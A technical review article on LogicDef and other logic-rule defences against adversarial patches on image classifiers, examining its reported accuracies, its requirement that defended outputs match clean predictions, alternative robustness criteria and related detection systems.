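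### Buildings, trees and cats

The paper gives separate results for six of the 150 labels. Three of them show how unevenly the rules work:

| Label | Clean, undefended | Adversarial training | Both sets of rules, generated relations | Both sets of rules, annotated relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.639 | 0.061 | 0.694 | 0.804 |
| Tree | 0.601 | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.731 |
| Cat | 0.772 | 0.271 | 0.571 | 0.593 |

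The defended model recognised buildings and trees better under attack than the original classifier did without an attack. With annotated relations, it correctly labelled some buildings that the classifier had got wrong on the clean image, and these made up at least 16.5% of all buildings. Such corrections raise accuracy but break the requirement that the defended output match the clean prediction.

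Part of the gain may come from applying the label "building" too freely. Accuracy for a single label normally counts only the objects that truly have it, so a model that labelled everything "building" would score 1 on that label. Two of the published rules label an object "building" if it has a light (confidence 0.89) or if a window is "of" it (0.85), but trains and buses also have lights and windows. Overall accuracy stayed below the clean figure, so the gains on buildings and trees must have come with losses on other labels.

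Cats were among the classes where the rules worked least well. The combined rules recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy, and with generated relations the ConceptNet rules alone reached only 0.372, compared with 0.556 for the learned rules. This is probably because cats share their most obvious parts, such as tails and paws, with other animals.

The six labels are also easier than the other 144 taken together. The classifier's clean accuracy on them ranged from 0.466 to 0.772, compared with 0.361 overall. The defended model with annotated relations also did better on them, with a lowest score of 0.465 compared with 0.349 overall.

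### Learning from few examples

Yang and colleagues also trained the rule learner on only 50, 100 or 500 examples of each specific label, such as "cat". They compared ordinary training with the top-down method, which starts from broad labels such as "animal".

| Training and relations | 50 examples | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, generated relations | 0.195 | 0.212 | 0.248 |
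| Top-down, generated relations | 0.231 | 0.234 | 0.254 |
| Ordinary, annotated relations | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.315 |
| Top-down, annotated relations | 0.289 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

In the paper, the results for ordinary training with annotated relations appear under a heading for the ConceptNet version. This is presumably a misprint, because rules from ConceptNet do not change with the number of training examples.

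Top-down training helped most when examples were scarce, adding more than three percentage points with 50 examples but less than one with 500. ConceptNet was a better source of rules than a small collection of scene graphs. With generated relations, its 297 rules reached 0.295, more than the learner achieved with 500 examples of each label. With annotated relations, ConceptNet's rules and the learner were about level, at 0.313 and 0.319 respectively.

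### Testing the parts of the system

To test the correction formula, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum of the classifier's and the rules' outputs. They report that the formula gave 30% better accuracy and a 50% lower false positive rate than the sum. The 30% is probably a relative gain. Learned rules reached only 0.314 or 0.336 in total, so a gain of 30 percentage points would mean the plain sum got almost no labels right. A relative gain would put the plain sum at about 0.24 or 0.26.

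They also varied the number of candidate labels the filter keeps, but the main text gives only the best range, 10 to 15, and leaves the details to an online supplement. The main text reports no test of the filter without the rules. The filter alone can undo an attack if the attacker's label is not among the 15 nearest and the true label has the highest remaining probability, so some of the accuracy credited to the rules may come from the filter.

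A rough calculation suggests that something other than the rules contributed to the restored accuracy. No rule can apply to the 50.1% of Visual Genome objects that have no annotated relation. If LogicDef's test set had the same proportion and the patches succeeded on all of these objects, the defended model would have to label about 70% of the remaining objects correctly (0.349 / 0.499) to reach its overall accuracy of 0.349. That is almost twice the classifier's clean accuracy and well above the 51% that similar rules achieved in Yang and Song's earlier test, where every surrounding object had its correct label.

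LogicDef takes the labels of the surrounding objects from the same classifier, which mislabels most objects even on clean images. Yang, Lu and colleagues tested how such errors affect a scene graph by giving random wrong labels to some of the objects that had relations. With 20% of these objects mislabelled, only 54.1% of the annotated triples could still be recovered, and with half mislabelled, only 22.1% could. LogicDef's rules are less fragile than these figures suggest, because a rule needs the correct label only for the anchor at the end of its path. However, if that anchor is a door and the classifier has labelled it "box", the rule cannot fire.

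The accuracy may be high because the researchers tested only objects that have relations. They prepared their images with the same software as the Graph R-CNN experiments but used 82,000 rather than 108,000, so they may have left some out. The accuracy may also be high because many patches never fooled the classifier.

### Missing measurements

The accuracy of the undefended classifier under attack would show how many patches worked, but the main text does not include it. Without this number, we cannot work out how much of the lost accuracy the rules restored:

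share restored = (defended − undefended) / (clean − undefended)

All three accuracies are overall figures, and the first two were measured under attack. If the patches had reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.02, the combined rules with generated relations would have restored 87% of the lost accuracy. If the patches had reduced it only to 0.25, the rules would have restored 59%. In both cases, the defended model would have 88% of the clean accuracy. The low score of adversarial training suggests that the patches were effective, but it comes from a different network.

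The defended model's accuracy on clean images is also missing. The 97% figure comes from comparing LogicDef under attack with the undefended classifier on clean images. The results for buildings and trees suggest that the rules might correct many ordinary mistakes too. If they raised clean accuracy to 0.42, the attack would still lower the defended model's accuracy by seven percentage points. If the rules instead lowered clean accuracy to 0.33, users would get less accurate results on most images, because most images are not attacked.

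LogicDef is also meant to give alerts, but the main text doesn't report how many attacks or how many clean images trigger one. The classifier mislabels 64% of objects even without an attack, so a conflict between its label and the rules may just as well result from an ordinary error.

Yang and colleagues also did not run an adaptive attack. They searched for patches without taking the rules, the relations or the filter into account, so the results don't estimate accuracy against an attacker who knows about these components.

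Yang and colleagues also did not compare LogicDef with defences designed for patches, although some existed by 2020. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes a method that covers one part of the image after another and classifies each version. If the cover is sufficiently larger than the patch, several versions hide the patch completely, so it cannot affect the classifier's predictions on them. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence with a certificate, a proof that no patch within a stated limit can change the prediction. Yang and colleagues cite this paper but object that certified methods require a lot of computation and usually do not scale to large networks. This may explain why they left out the certified defence, but it does not explain why they left out a simpler patch defence.

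The value of a comparison with another patch defence would have depended on the defence chosen. Chiang and colleagues found that simple attacks with full access to the network easily broke most existing patch defences, which cleaned up the image before classification, so outperforming one of those would have shown little.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the LogicDef experiment or a direct comparison with another defence. Mumuni and Mumuni describe the method in their 2024 survey and credit it with detecting implausible predictions, but do not retest it. *NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) presents another defence that combines a neural network with logical rules. It does not discuss LogicDef in its review of earlier work, and its tests use small changes across whole images of traffic signs instead of patches.

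Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested patch defences in general more systematically in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which covered 11 defences, 13 patch attacks and 11 object detectors. They found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that used complex or randomised models, or relied on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well. These results do not transfer directly to LogicDef, because detectors have to find objects as well as label them.

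## Requiring the defended output to match the clean prediction

Yang and colleagues consider a defence successful if the defended model outputs the clean prediction, which is the label the original classifier gives to the unattacked image, even if that label is wrong. The experiment therefore compared LogicDef's accuracy under attack with the original classifier's accuracy on clean images.

### The definition

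In Definition 1 of the LogicDef paper, the task is to find an interpretable model M_def such that:

M_def(Iₓ + δ̂; Ĝ, R) = f(Iₓ), for all images I and all objects x in I

As before, f is the original classifier, Iₓ is the region containing object x, and δ̂ is the attacker's patch. Ĝ is the scene graph obtained after the attack, and R is the set of rules. Both sides of the equation are labels, so it can hold even if the defended model is far more or less confident than the classifier.

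The requirement applies to "all images" and "all objects", so a single object with a different label violates it. Testing a sample of images cannot show that it holds, and Yang and colleagues do not try to prove it for LogicDef, so the definition states an aim. In practice, one would measure the agreement rate, which is the share of images (here, objects) for which the defended output under attack equals the clean prediction.

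The requirement is much less strict about the attack. It covers only the patch δ̂, which the attacker optimised to stop f from outputting the true label, without taking M_def into account. To cover adaptive attacks, the equation would have to hold for every patch δ in the permitted set Δ:

M_def(Iₓ + δ; Ĝ, R) = f(Iₓ), for all I, x and δ in Δ

Suppose a developer trains a second network to imitate f, and patches made against f happen not to fool the second network. Leaving aside that it is not interpretable, this network would satisfy Definition 1 as a defended model. An attacker could still make new patches against it, perhaps as easily as against f.

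If the requirement holds for every object, the defended model is right under attack exactly when f is right on the clean image, so its accuracy under this attack equals f's clean accuracy. In the LogicDef experiment, f's clean accuracy was 0.361, so perfect matching would preserve a wrong label on about 64 objects in 100. A model that labelled every attacked object correctly would violate the requirement on those objects.

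LogicDef is not built to reproduce such errors. A rule's confidence depends on how often it gives the annotators' label, and the correction formula moves probability towards labels that fit the scene. Neither step uses the clean prediction, which the system cannot observe once the image has changed. Suppose f labels a clean picture of a bus "train", and a patch changes this to "cat". The rules have a fair chance of producing "bus", but little in them favours "train". When f misclassifies the clean object, matching its prediction is therefore often harder than giving the correct label, and it is less useful.

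### When no model can meet the requirement

Because users do not know which pictures an attacker has altered, it is natural to expect the defended model to output the clean prediction on unattacked pictures too. This means adding "no change" to the permitted set Δ, which can make the requirement contradict itself.

Take an image x that f labels "train", and a patch δ that changes the label to "cat". Call the attacked picture z, so that z = x + δ. If z also counts as a clean image, two conditions apply to it:

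M_def(z) = f(x) = train, because z is an attacked version of x

M_def(z) = f(z) = cat, because z is also a clean image without any change

A model gives each input one label, so no model can meet both conditions. If every possible picture counts as clean, each successful attack on f creates such a contradiction. The requirement could then be met only for a classifier that no permitted change can fool, and such a classifier needs no defence.

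The solution is to apply the requirement only to natural images, meaning those that nobody has altered to cause an error. The attacked picture z is then no longer in the clean set, so the second condition no longer applies and "train" is the only label required. Definition 1 does not state this restriction, though Yang and colleagues presumably intend it. With printed patches, it can be hard to tell natural images from attacked ones, because a photograph of a train with a harmless sticker is a natural image.

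A conflict remains if attackers can turn two natural images with different clean predictions into the same picture. In the simplest case, two photographs differ only inside an area that one patch can cover, so pasting the same patch over it makes them identical.

The photographs may even differ in two such areas, A and B. In the first photograph, the attacker pastes the second photograph's content over A. In the second, the attacker pastes the first photograph's content over B. Both results now show the second photograph's content in A and the first's in B. If a patch can cover 20% of an object's region, two regions can differ over up to 40% of their area and still conflict. Likewise, under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, two images that differ by up to 2ε conflict, because the image halfway between them is within ε of both.

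A scene graph generated from the attacked picture does not resolve the conflict, since identical pictures give identical graphs. Relations annotated on the clean photographs could resolve it, because they may differ between the two originals. This is another advantage of LogicDef's setting, which uses annotated relations.

If no such pair of natural images exists, every attacked picture has only one required label, so some function outputs that label for each picture. This does not show that a scene graph and a set of rules can compute the function.

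Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, calculated how much conflicts of this kind cost even the best possible classifier. They used true labels, but the same calculation works with clean predictions. They group images with different labels if an attacker can turn all of them into one shared picture. Let pᵢ be the frequency of image i, and let qᵢ be the probability that the model gives it the required label under the worst permitted attack. The best achievable score is then:

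the maximum of Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, where the values of qᵢ within each group add up to at most 1

The limit is 1 because the probabilities of all labels for the shared picture add up to 1. With two equally common images in conflict, no model can score more than one half. With three equally common images, a model can still score one half by choosing at random between the two candidates if each pair has a shared picture but no picture is shared by all three. If a single picture can come from all three, the best score is one third.

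Conflicts under small pixel changes seem to be rare between images with different true labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance. With the usual limit of 8/255, two images can conflict only if they are at most about 0.063 apart. The exceptions in the other datasets were a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with different labels.

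This finding gives little reassurance about the matching requirement because it does not cover patches and it concerns true labels, whereas matching depends on the classifier's labels. If f labels one of two nearly identical photographs of a train "train" and the other "bus", the clean predictions conflict even though the true labels do not. A classifier that mislabels 64% of objects may well produce many such pairs.

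### Why accuracy does not measure agreement

LogicDef's best accuracy under attack was 0.349, compared with 0.361 for the undefended classifier on clean images. These figures look like near-perfect matching, but they are compatible with almost any agreement rate. The following table shows three invented ways in which 1,000 objects could produce them:

| Outcome | Near-perfect matching | Partial matching | No matching |
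|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 349 | 280 | 0 |
| Only the clean prediction right | 12 | 81 | 361 |
| Only the defended output right | 0 | 69 | 349 |
| Both wrong, same label | 639 | 300 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 0 | 270 | 290 |
| Agreement rate | 98.8% | 58% | 0% |

In every column, the clean prediction is right for 361 objects and the defended output for 349. The highest possible agreement follows from the difference between the two accuracies, p and q. If one is right more often than the other, they must disagree on at least that many objects:

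agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q| = 1 − |0.361 − 0.349| = 98.8%

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the same upper bound for comparing the errors of neural networks and people. Its lower bound, |p + q − 1|, would be 29% here, but that bound counts two wrong answers as consistent even if they are different. Matching the clean prediction requires identical labels, so the lower limit is 0%.

Software developers face a similar problem when they replace one model with another. They call the share of cases in which the two models' predictions differ "churn". *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%, whose predictions may differ in 1% to 19% of cases. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also derives it as a general result. This limit is informative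 for accurate models, but the error rates in the LogicDef experiment were 63.9% and 65.1%, which add up to more than 100%, so it does not rule out complete disagreement.

The results for individual labels narrow the range. For objects that share a true label, both outputs are right in at least p + q − 1 of cases. With annotated relations and both sets of rules, this gives:

| Label | Clean, undefended | Attacked, defended | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
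|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.639 | 0.804 | 44.3% | 83.5% |
| Tree | 0.601 | 0.731 | 33.2% | 87.0% |
| Cat | 0.772 | 0.593 | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| Sign | 0.721 | 0.714 | 43.5% | 99.3% |

The corrections to at least 16.5% of buildings were probably improvements, unless the annotations were wrong. For at least 17.9% of cats, LogicDef violated the requirement in the opposite way, giving a wrong defended output when the clean prediction was right. Measuring only the agreement rate would penalize both kinds of disagreement equally.

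Gains and losses on different labels also cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the highest possible agreement must be below 98.8%. For example, if buildings made up 5% of all objects, corrections to buildings would have raised overall accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Errors on other objects would then have had to lower it by about 2.0 points to produce the observed net fall of 1.2, and the highest possible agreement would be about 97%.

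### Four criteria for a successful defence

Matching the clean prediction is one of several criteria that researchers could use. The differences are easiest to see with an invented defended model and three attacked pictures, whose true labels the attack does not change:

| Picture | True label | Clean prediction | Defended output, no attack | Defended output, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | train | train | train | no answer |
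| 2 | tram | bus | tram | tram |
| 3 | plane | bird | bird | bird |

In the next table, M is the defended model, f is the original classifier, c(x) is the true label of image x, and x′ is the attacked version of x.

| Criterion | Condition | Train | Tram | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the clean prediction | M(x′) = f(x) | fails | fails | passes |
| Match the truth | M(x′) = c(x) | fails | passes | fails |
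| Keep the output constant | M(x′) = M(x) | fails | passes | passes |
| Be right or abstain | M(x) = c(x), and M(x′) is c(x) or no answer | passes | passes | fails |

The only picture that meets the matching requirement is the plane, which the defended model labels wrongly.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues distinguish a "robust" classifier, whose output stays the same under every permitted change, from an "astute" one, whose output also stays correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture, which is perfectly robust but useless. The matching requirement excludes this model as long as the original classifier gives different labels to different images. If "no change" is a permitted attack, matching means that the defence leaves every clean prediction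 as it was and keeps its output constant under attack.

A defence can also preserve a classifier's output under attack without bringing it closer to human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained classifiers on images generated to make pairs of them disagree. For each image, 10 people chose between the two disputed labels. Each classifier's choice matched an individual participant's in only 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, about the same as guessing, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it in 85.0% to 86.8%. The images are deliberately extreme, so these figures do not estimate performance on ordinary photographs.

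A defended output can also be checked against the true label of either the original input or the altered one, since an attack may change what a picture shows. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares definitions of robustness for a single model h. Some researchers compare the model's output on the altered input, h(x′), with its output on the original, h(x). Others compare h(x′) with the original true label, c(x), or with the true label of the altered input, c(x′). All three comparisons give the same result if the model labels the original correctly and the attack leaves the true label unchanged. LogicDef's classifier mislabels 64% of the original objects, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal here. LogicDef's matching requirement differs from all three because it compares the outputs of two different models.

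Diochnos and colleagues favour comparing the model's output with c(x′), the true label of the altered input, because only a mismatch with this label guarantees that the input is misclassified. A model that is always right never fails this comparison, but it can fail the other two because its output changes whenever the true label changes.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example using strings of zeros and ones. The true label depends on whether a string contains an even number of ones, so changing any single digit changes the label. A perfect model therefore fails the comparison with c(x) on every string. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that if the attacker can make any change, a model that always gives the same output does best by this comparison.

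Comparing the output with c(x′) requires someone to label the altered inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues also show that ordinary data may not be enough to determine those labels. Suppose the first two digits are equal in every natural string, and the true label is either always the first digit or always the second. Natural examples can't distinguish these two possibilities, however many there are. Once an attacker changes one of the two digits, the possibilities give different labels, so any model must have an error rate of at least 50% under one of them.

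Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, argue for comparing a network's output on a changed input with its output on the original, rather than with the true label. Training against the true label penalises a network that is stable but wrong, and so mixes robustness with accuracy. They also object to comparing only the predicted labels. In their example, a network assigns a 51% probability to a handwritten digit being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label may flip although the output has hardly moved. If the change raises it to 91%, the label stays the same although the output has moved a lot.

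LogicDef's requirement has the same weakness because it compares only the predicted labels, not the confidence in them. For example, a classifier may narrowly favour "train" over "bus" on the clean image, while a single rule can make the defended model almost certain of "train" under attack.

The same network can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other. Casadio and colleagues trained one network on pictures of clothing and another on traffic signs, then used a verification program to check each on 200 test images. For 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic sign images, no permitted change moved the output more than a set distance from the original output. But the networks gave the true label under every permitted change for only 34% of the clothing images and 4.5% of the traffic sign images.

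Tramèr (2021) formalizes this criterion in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The model must label the clean image correctly and must either correctly label or reject every altered version. The condition on clean images rules out a model that rejects everything.

Abstaining resolves the conflict between two natural images that attackers can turn into the same picture, because the model can refuse to label that picture. However, Tramèr proved that the option to abstain does not make the criterion much easier to meet. Any model that meets it for changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that is always right for changes up to ε/2. When the model rejects a picture, this classifier searches for an accepted picture within ε/2 and outputs its label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is accepted and lies within that distance. Any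 picture it finds is within ε of the original, where the model either abstains or gives the correct label, so an accepted picture must have the correct label.

The search is too slow for practical use, but the theorem can be used to check published results. Tramèr examined 14 defences that detect attacks and found that 12 of them, if they worked as claimed, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which makes those claims doubtful. The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of patches needed to turn one picture into another. A model that always either classifies correctly or abstains against two patches could therefore be turned into a classifier that is always correct against one.

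### Changes that alter the true label

The matching requirement treats the clean prediction as the right answer for the attacked picture. This makes sense only if the attack leaves the object recognisable as what it was. If the attack turns the object into something else, a defended model that matches the clean prediction is wrong about the attacked picture, even if the clean prediction was correct for the original.

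In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues deliberately made such changes to images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each image, their program looked for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

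With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%. The next test used a model certified to keep the original correct label on at least 87% of test images within this limit. On the program's images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the researcher's images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of the altered images.

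Making models more robust made this problem worse. Among images the program successfully altered within a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none.

A limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so this result does not carry over directly. But there are signs of the same problem at smaller limits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because some images no longer fit their original labels.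 *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of up to 8/255 that fooled one model "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way.

Patches can change the true label more directly, since the attacker controls every pixel inside them. Suppose a classifier reads speed limits, and someone covers the "3" on a 30 sign with a printed "8". The picture now shows an 80 sign, but the defended output must still be "30" to match the clean prediction. A driver might want that answer, because the legal limit has not changed, but a person asked to label the picture would answer "80". If the classifier had a single label for all signs, the same patch would leave the true label unchanged. Whether an alteration changes the true label therefore depends on the set of labels and on what the output is for.

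Rules that rely on an object's surroundings are poorly suited to detecting a real change in the object. They use parts of the scene that the patch leaves unchanged, such as the tracks under a train, so they support the old label whether the patch has fooled the classifier or has truly replaced the object.

The patches in the LogicDef experiment probably changed few true labels. The attacker optimised them to make the classifier fail, not to imitate another object, and they covered at most a fifth of each region. They could still hide the detail that identifies an object, especially if the region is mostly background. In that case the picture may have no clear true label, and a defended model that outputs the clean prediction is guessing from the surroundings.

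### The case for matching, and how to test it

Despite these problems, the clean prediction is a convenient reference because the original classifier can produce it for any unattacked image. A developer could test the defence on thousands of a customer's pictures without paying anyone to label them.

Matching also isolates the effect of the attack. If a classifier mislabels a bus in the clean image and the defended model makes the same error under attack, the attack did not cause the error, but robust accuracy still counts it as a failure. Robust accuracy can also rise because a defence corrects ordinary errors, and these corrections can hide damage elsewhere, as LogicDef's results for buildings and cats show. An organisation that has already tested and approved a classifier may prefer a defence that does not change its behaviour unexpectedly.

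These advantages support measuring the agreement rate, but not making perfect agreement the goal. When a classifier is right only 36% of the time, a defence that improved on its clean predictions would be more valuable than one that reproduced them. The requirement makes more sense for a highly accurate classifier, whose clean predictions are nearly always correct.

The most direct test would compare f(x) with M_def(x′) for each object. Yang and colleagues needed both labels to calculate their accuracies, so if they kept the individual outputs, the test would require no new attack. A random sample of 1,000 objects would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about three percentage points. Sorting those objects into the five outcomes in the table of invented examples would show how often the defence corrected an ordinary error and how often it lost a correct label.

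The agreement rate needs a baseline because some patches fail. If the attack leaves the classifier's label unchanged on 40% of objects, the undefended classifier already has an agreement rate of 40%. The classifier mislabels 64% of objects even before the attack. The patch search only tries to prevent the true label, so it has little to optimise on these objects, and many of their wrong labels may stay the same even without the rules.

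Two models can also seem consistent by chance. If LogicDef's errors were unrelated to those of the original classifier, both would be right or both wrong on about 54% of objects:

0.361 × 0.349 + 0.639 × 0.651 ≈ 0.54

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses a standard correction for this:

κ = (observed consistency − expected consistency) / (1 − expected consistency)

A κ of 0 means the two models are no more consistent than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same objects. In the invented case of partial matching, both models are right on 280 objects and both are wrong on 570, so the observed consistency is 0.85 and κ is about 0.67. This measure ignores which wrong label each model gives, so it can supplement the agreement rate but not replace it.

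A separate measurement, the defended model's agreement with f on clean images, would show how often the rules overrule the classifier when there is no attack to correct.

All of these tests could use the existing patches, but testing the stronger requirement, which covers every permitted patch, would need new ones. The attacker would search for a patch that makes M_def(x′) differ from f(x), and the search would include the rules and the filter. Random patches would not be enough. When Casadio and colleagues altered images at random, their networks appeared to meet the robustness conditions at least 98% of the time, because random sampling rarely finds the harmful changes. A targeted search gives an upper limit on the agreement rate under the worst attack, since a better attacker might find more failures. A lower limit would require a proof that covers every permitted patch.

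## Rules used to reject images, train networks or combine predictions

LogicDef uses rules to change the probabilities a classifier has already produced. Other systems use rules to reject images, to train the network, or to combine a classifier's output with the outputs of separate models. How a system uses rules determines which components an attacker has to fool.

### Rejecting contradictory labels

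A multi-label classifier can give an image several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". Each label has its own probability, and the probabilities do not have to add up to one. An attack that adds a false label may therefore leave it in conflict with the others. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, used such conflicts to detect attacks. They illustrate the method with four rules:

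Animal(X) ← Cat(X)

Vehicle(X) ← Motorbike(X)

¬Animal(X) ← Vehicle(X)

Cat(X) ∨ Animal(X) ∨ Motorbike(X) ∨ Vehicle(X)

The sign ∨ means "or", so the last rule requires every image to have at least one of the four labels. Without this rule, an attacker could satisfy the other three by suppressing every label, because an if-then rule cannot fail when its condition is false.

Like LogicDef's rule learner, the system treats truth as a number between 0 and 1. A rule "if A, then B" fails when A is true and B is false, so the system measures its violation as:

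violation = p_A × (1 − p_B)

It adds up the violations of all the rules, with a weight for each rule, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected about 10% of a set of unaltered images. The following invented probabilities show how this works for a picture of a motorbike, with a weight of 1 for every rule:

| Label | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that accounts for the rules |
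|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Animal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Motorbike | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vehicle | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Total violation | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the system rejects only the picture in the middle column, which it labels both "cat" and "vehicle".

Melacci and colleagues also added the total violation to the error that the network minimises during training. Checking the rules does not require correct labels, so the network could learn from unlabelled images too. This improved ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the accuracy of a network with a newly trained final layer rose from 53.3% to 55.6%.

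For a dataset of objects and their parts, some rules go from an object to its parts, the opposite direction to LogicDef's. One requires a motorbike to have a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle. Missing parts therefore count against a label, which LogicDef's correction formula does not allow.

The researchers first tested attacks that were made on a substitute network and did not take the rules into account. Rejection clearly improved the results on all three datasets, but the scoring favours it. Rejecting an image counts as a success if the image was attacked and as an error otherwise. Since the system rejects about 10% of unaltered images, even a harmless change to those images can turn the errors into successes.

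Rejection worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the rules only link each class to one of 20 broader classes. Successful attacks often changed both labels together, so the two still agreed. This probably happens because a network uses similar features to predict both.

Melacci and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. The attacker minimised the rule violation while changing the label. In one example, the label of an albatross image changed to "ostrich". The violation first rose above the threshold, then fell below it as the search continued, so the system accepted the image. Accuracy dropped much further than in the first test, although on the animal dataset the attacker needed larger changes to fool networks trained with rules.

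The researchers argue that attackers will often not know the rules. This may be true of specialised knowledge, but simple rules, such as that a cat is an animal, are easy to guess. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes attacks designed to keep related labels consistent.

### Scoring the plausibility of a scene

Handwritten rules cover only the relations that somebody thought to include. In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) instead learned from data which objects tend to appear together. Their system writes an object detector's output as a sentence. Each "word", such as "bus, centre", combines an object's label with its position in a three-by-three grid. With 80 labels and nine positions, the vocabulary has 720 words.

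The researchers trained a small language model on sentences from correctly labelled photographs. The model learned to fill in hidden words using the rest of the sentence. To check a new image, the system hides each word in turn and looks up the probability that the model gives to the word the detector reported. The score of the image is the lowest of these probabilities:

score = min over i of p(wᵢ | all the other words)

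Suppose a street scene contains a bus, a car and a traffic light. If an attack changes "bus" to "boat", the model should give "boat" a very low probability in the sentence describing the scene, and the system flags the image. The same calculation can flag an unaltered photograph of a boat on a trailer, because the minimum probability depends only on the least expected object.

Yin and colleagues considered scene graphs with richer relations, but judged that graph generators made too many mistakes even on unaltered images. Their system therefore uses only labels and rough positions. It can identify the object that does not fit, but has no readable rule to explain why.

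They tested 10,000 attacks of most types, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. The table shows the results for one detector, Faster R-CNN, on two standard photograph collections. Each number is the probability that a random attacked image scores lower than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Attack | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 0.88 | 0.84 |
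| Hide an object | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Add a false object | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Attacks that hid an object in a COCO photograph were almost undetectable, because these photographs contain 7.7 objects on average and the remaining ones usually still form a plausible scene. The test also left out images with only one object, since these have no context to check.

Yin and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the object detector and call this the strongest possible attack, but the attacker did not try to fool the language model. They acknowledge that the system misses changes that fit the scene, such as labelling a bus "car", and argue that such errors tend to be less harmful. That depends on the labels, because a speed limit of 80 fits the same roadside as a limit of 30, and confusing the two could be dangerous.

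### Comparing graphs over time and between sensors

Two systems from 2025 compare one scene graph with another instead of checking a single graph for plausibility.

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks on headsets and phones that overlay virtual objects on the real world. For example, an attacker might cover a "no parking" sign with the words "free parking". This misleads the person directly, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

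The CADAR system uses GPT-4.1 and other networks to describe the objects and relations in each video frame. It tracks each object with a particle filter, a statistical method that combines many noisy observations into a steadier estimate. If an object's description or appearance differs too much from earlier frames, the system reports an attack. It also reports an important object that disappears for two frames, or a new object that seems unreasonable in the scene.

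On a dataset with 160 attack videos, CADAR identified the type of attack with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5. The comparison is uneven because the researchers scored CADAR on individual frames and the other models on whole videos. CADAR also requires reference frames from before the attack, and its accuracy on altered text rose from about 55% to 80% when the number of these frames increased from 3 to 11. The attacks in the videos targeted the user's understanding of the scene, not the networks that build the graph.

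Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, compare graphs from two sensors on a vehicle, a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. In the attack they study, the attacker alters the LiDAR data so that another vehicle seems nearer or farther away along the same line of sight. The shift can exceed 40 metres, but the other vehicle still appears in the right place from the camera's position, so ordinary checks find no conflict.

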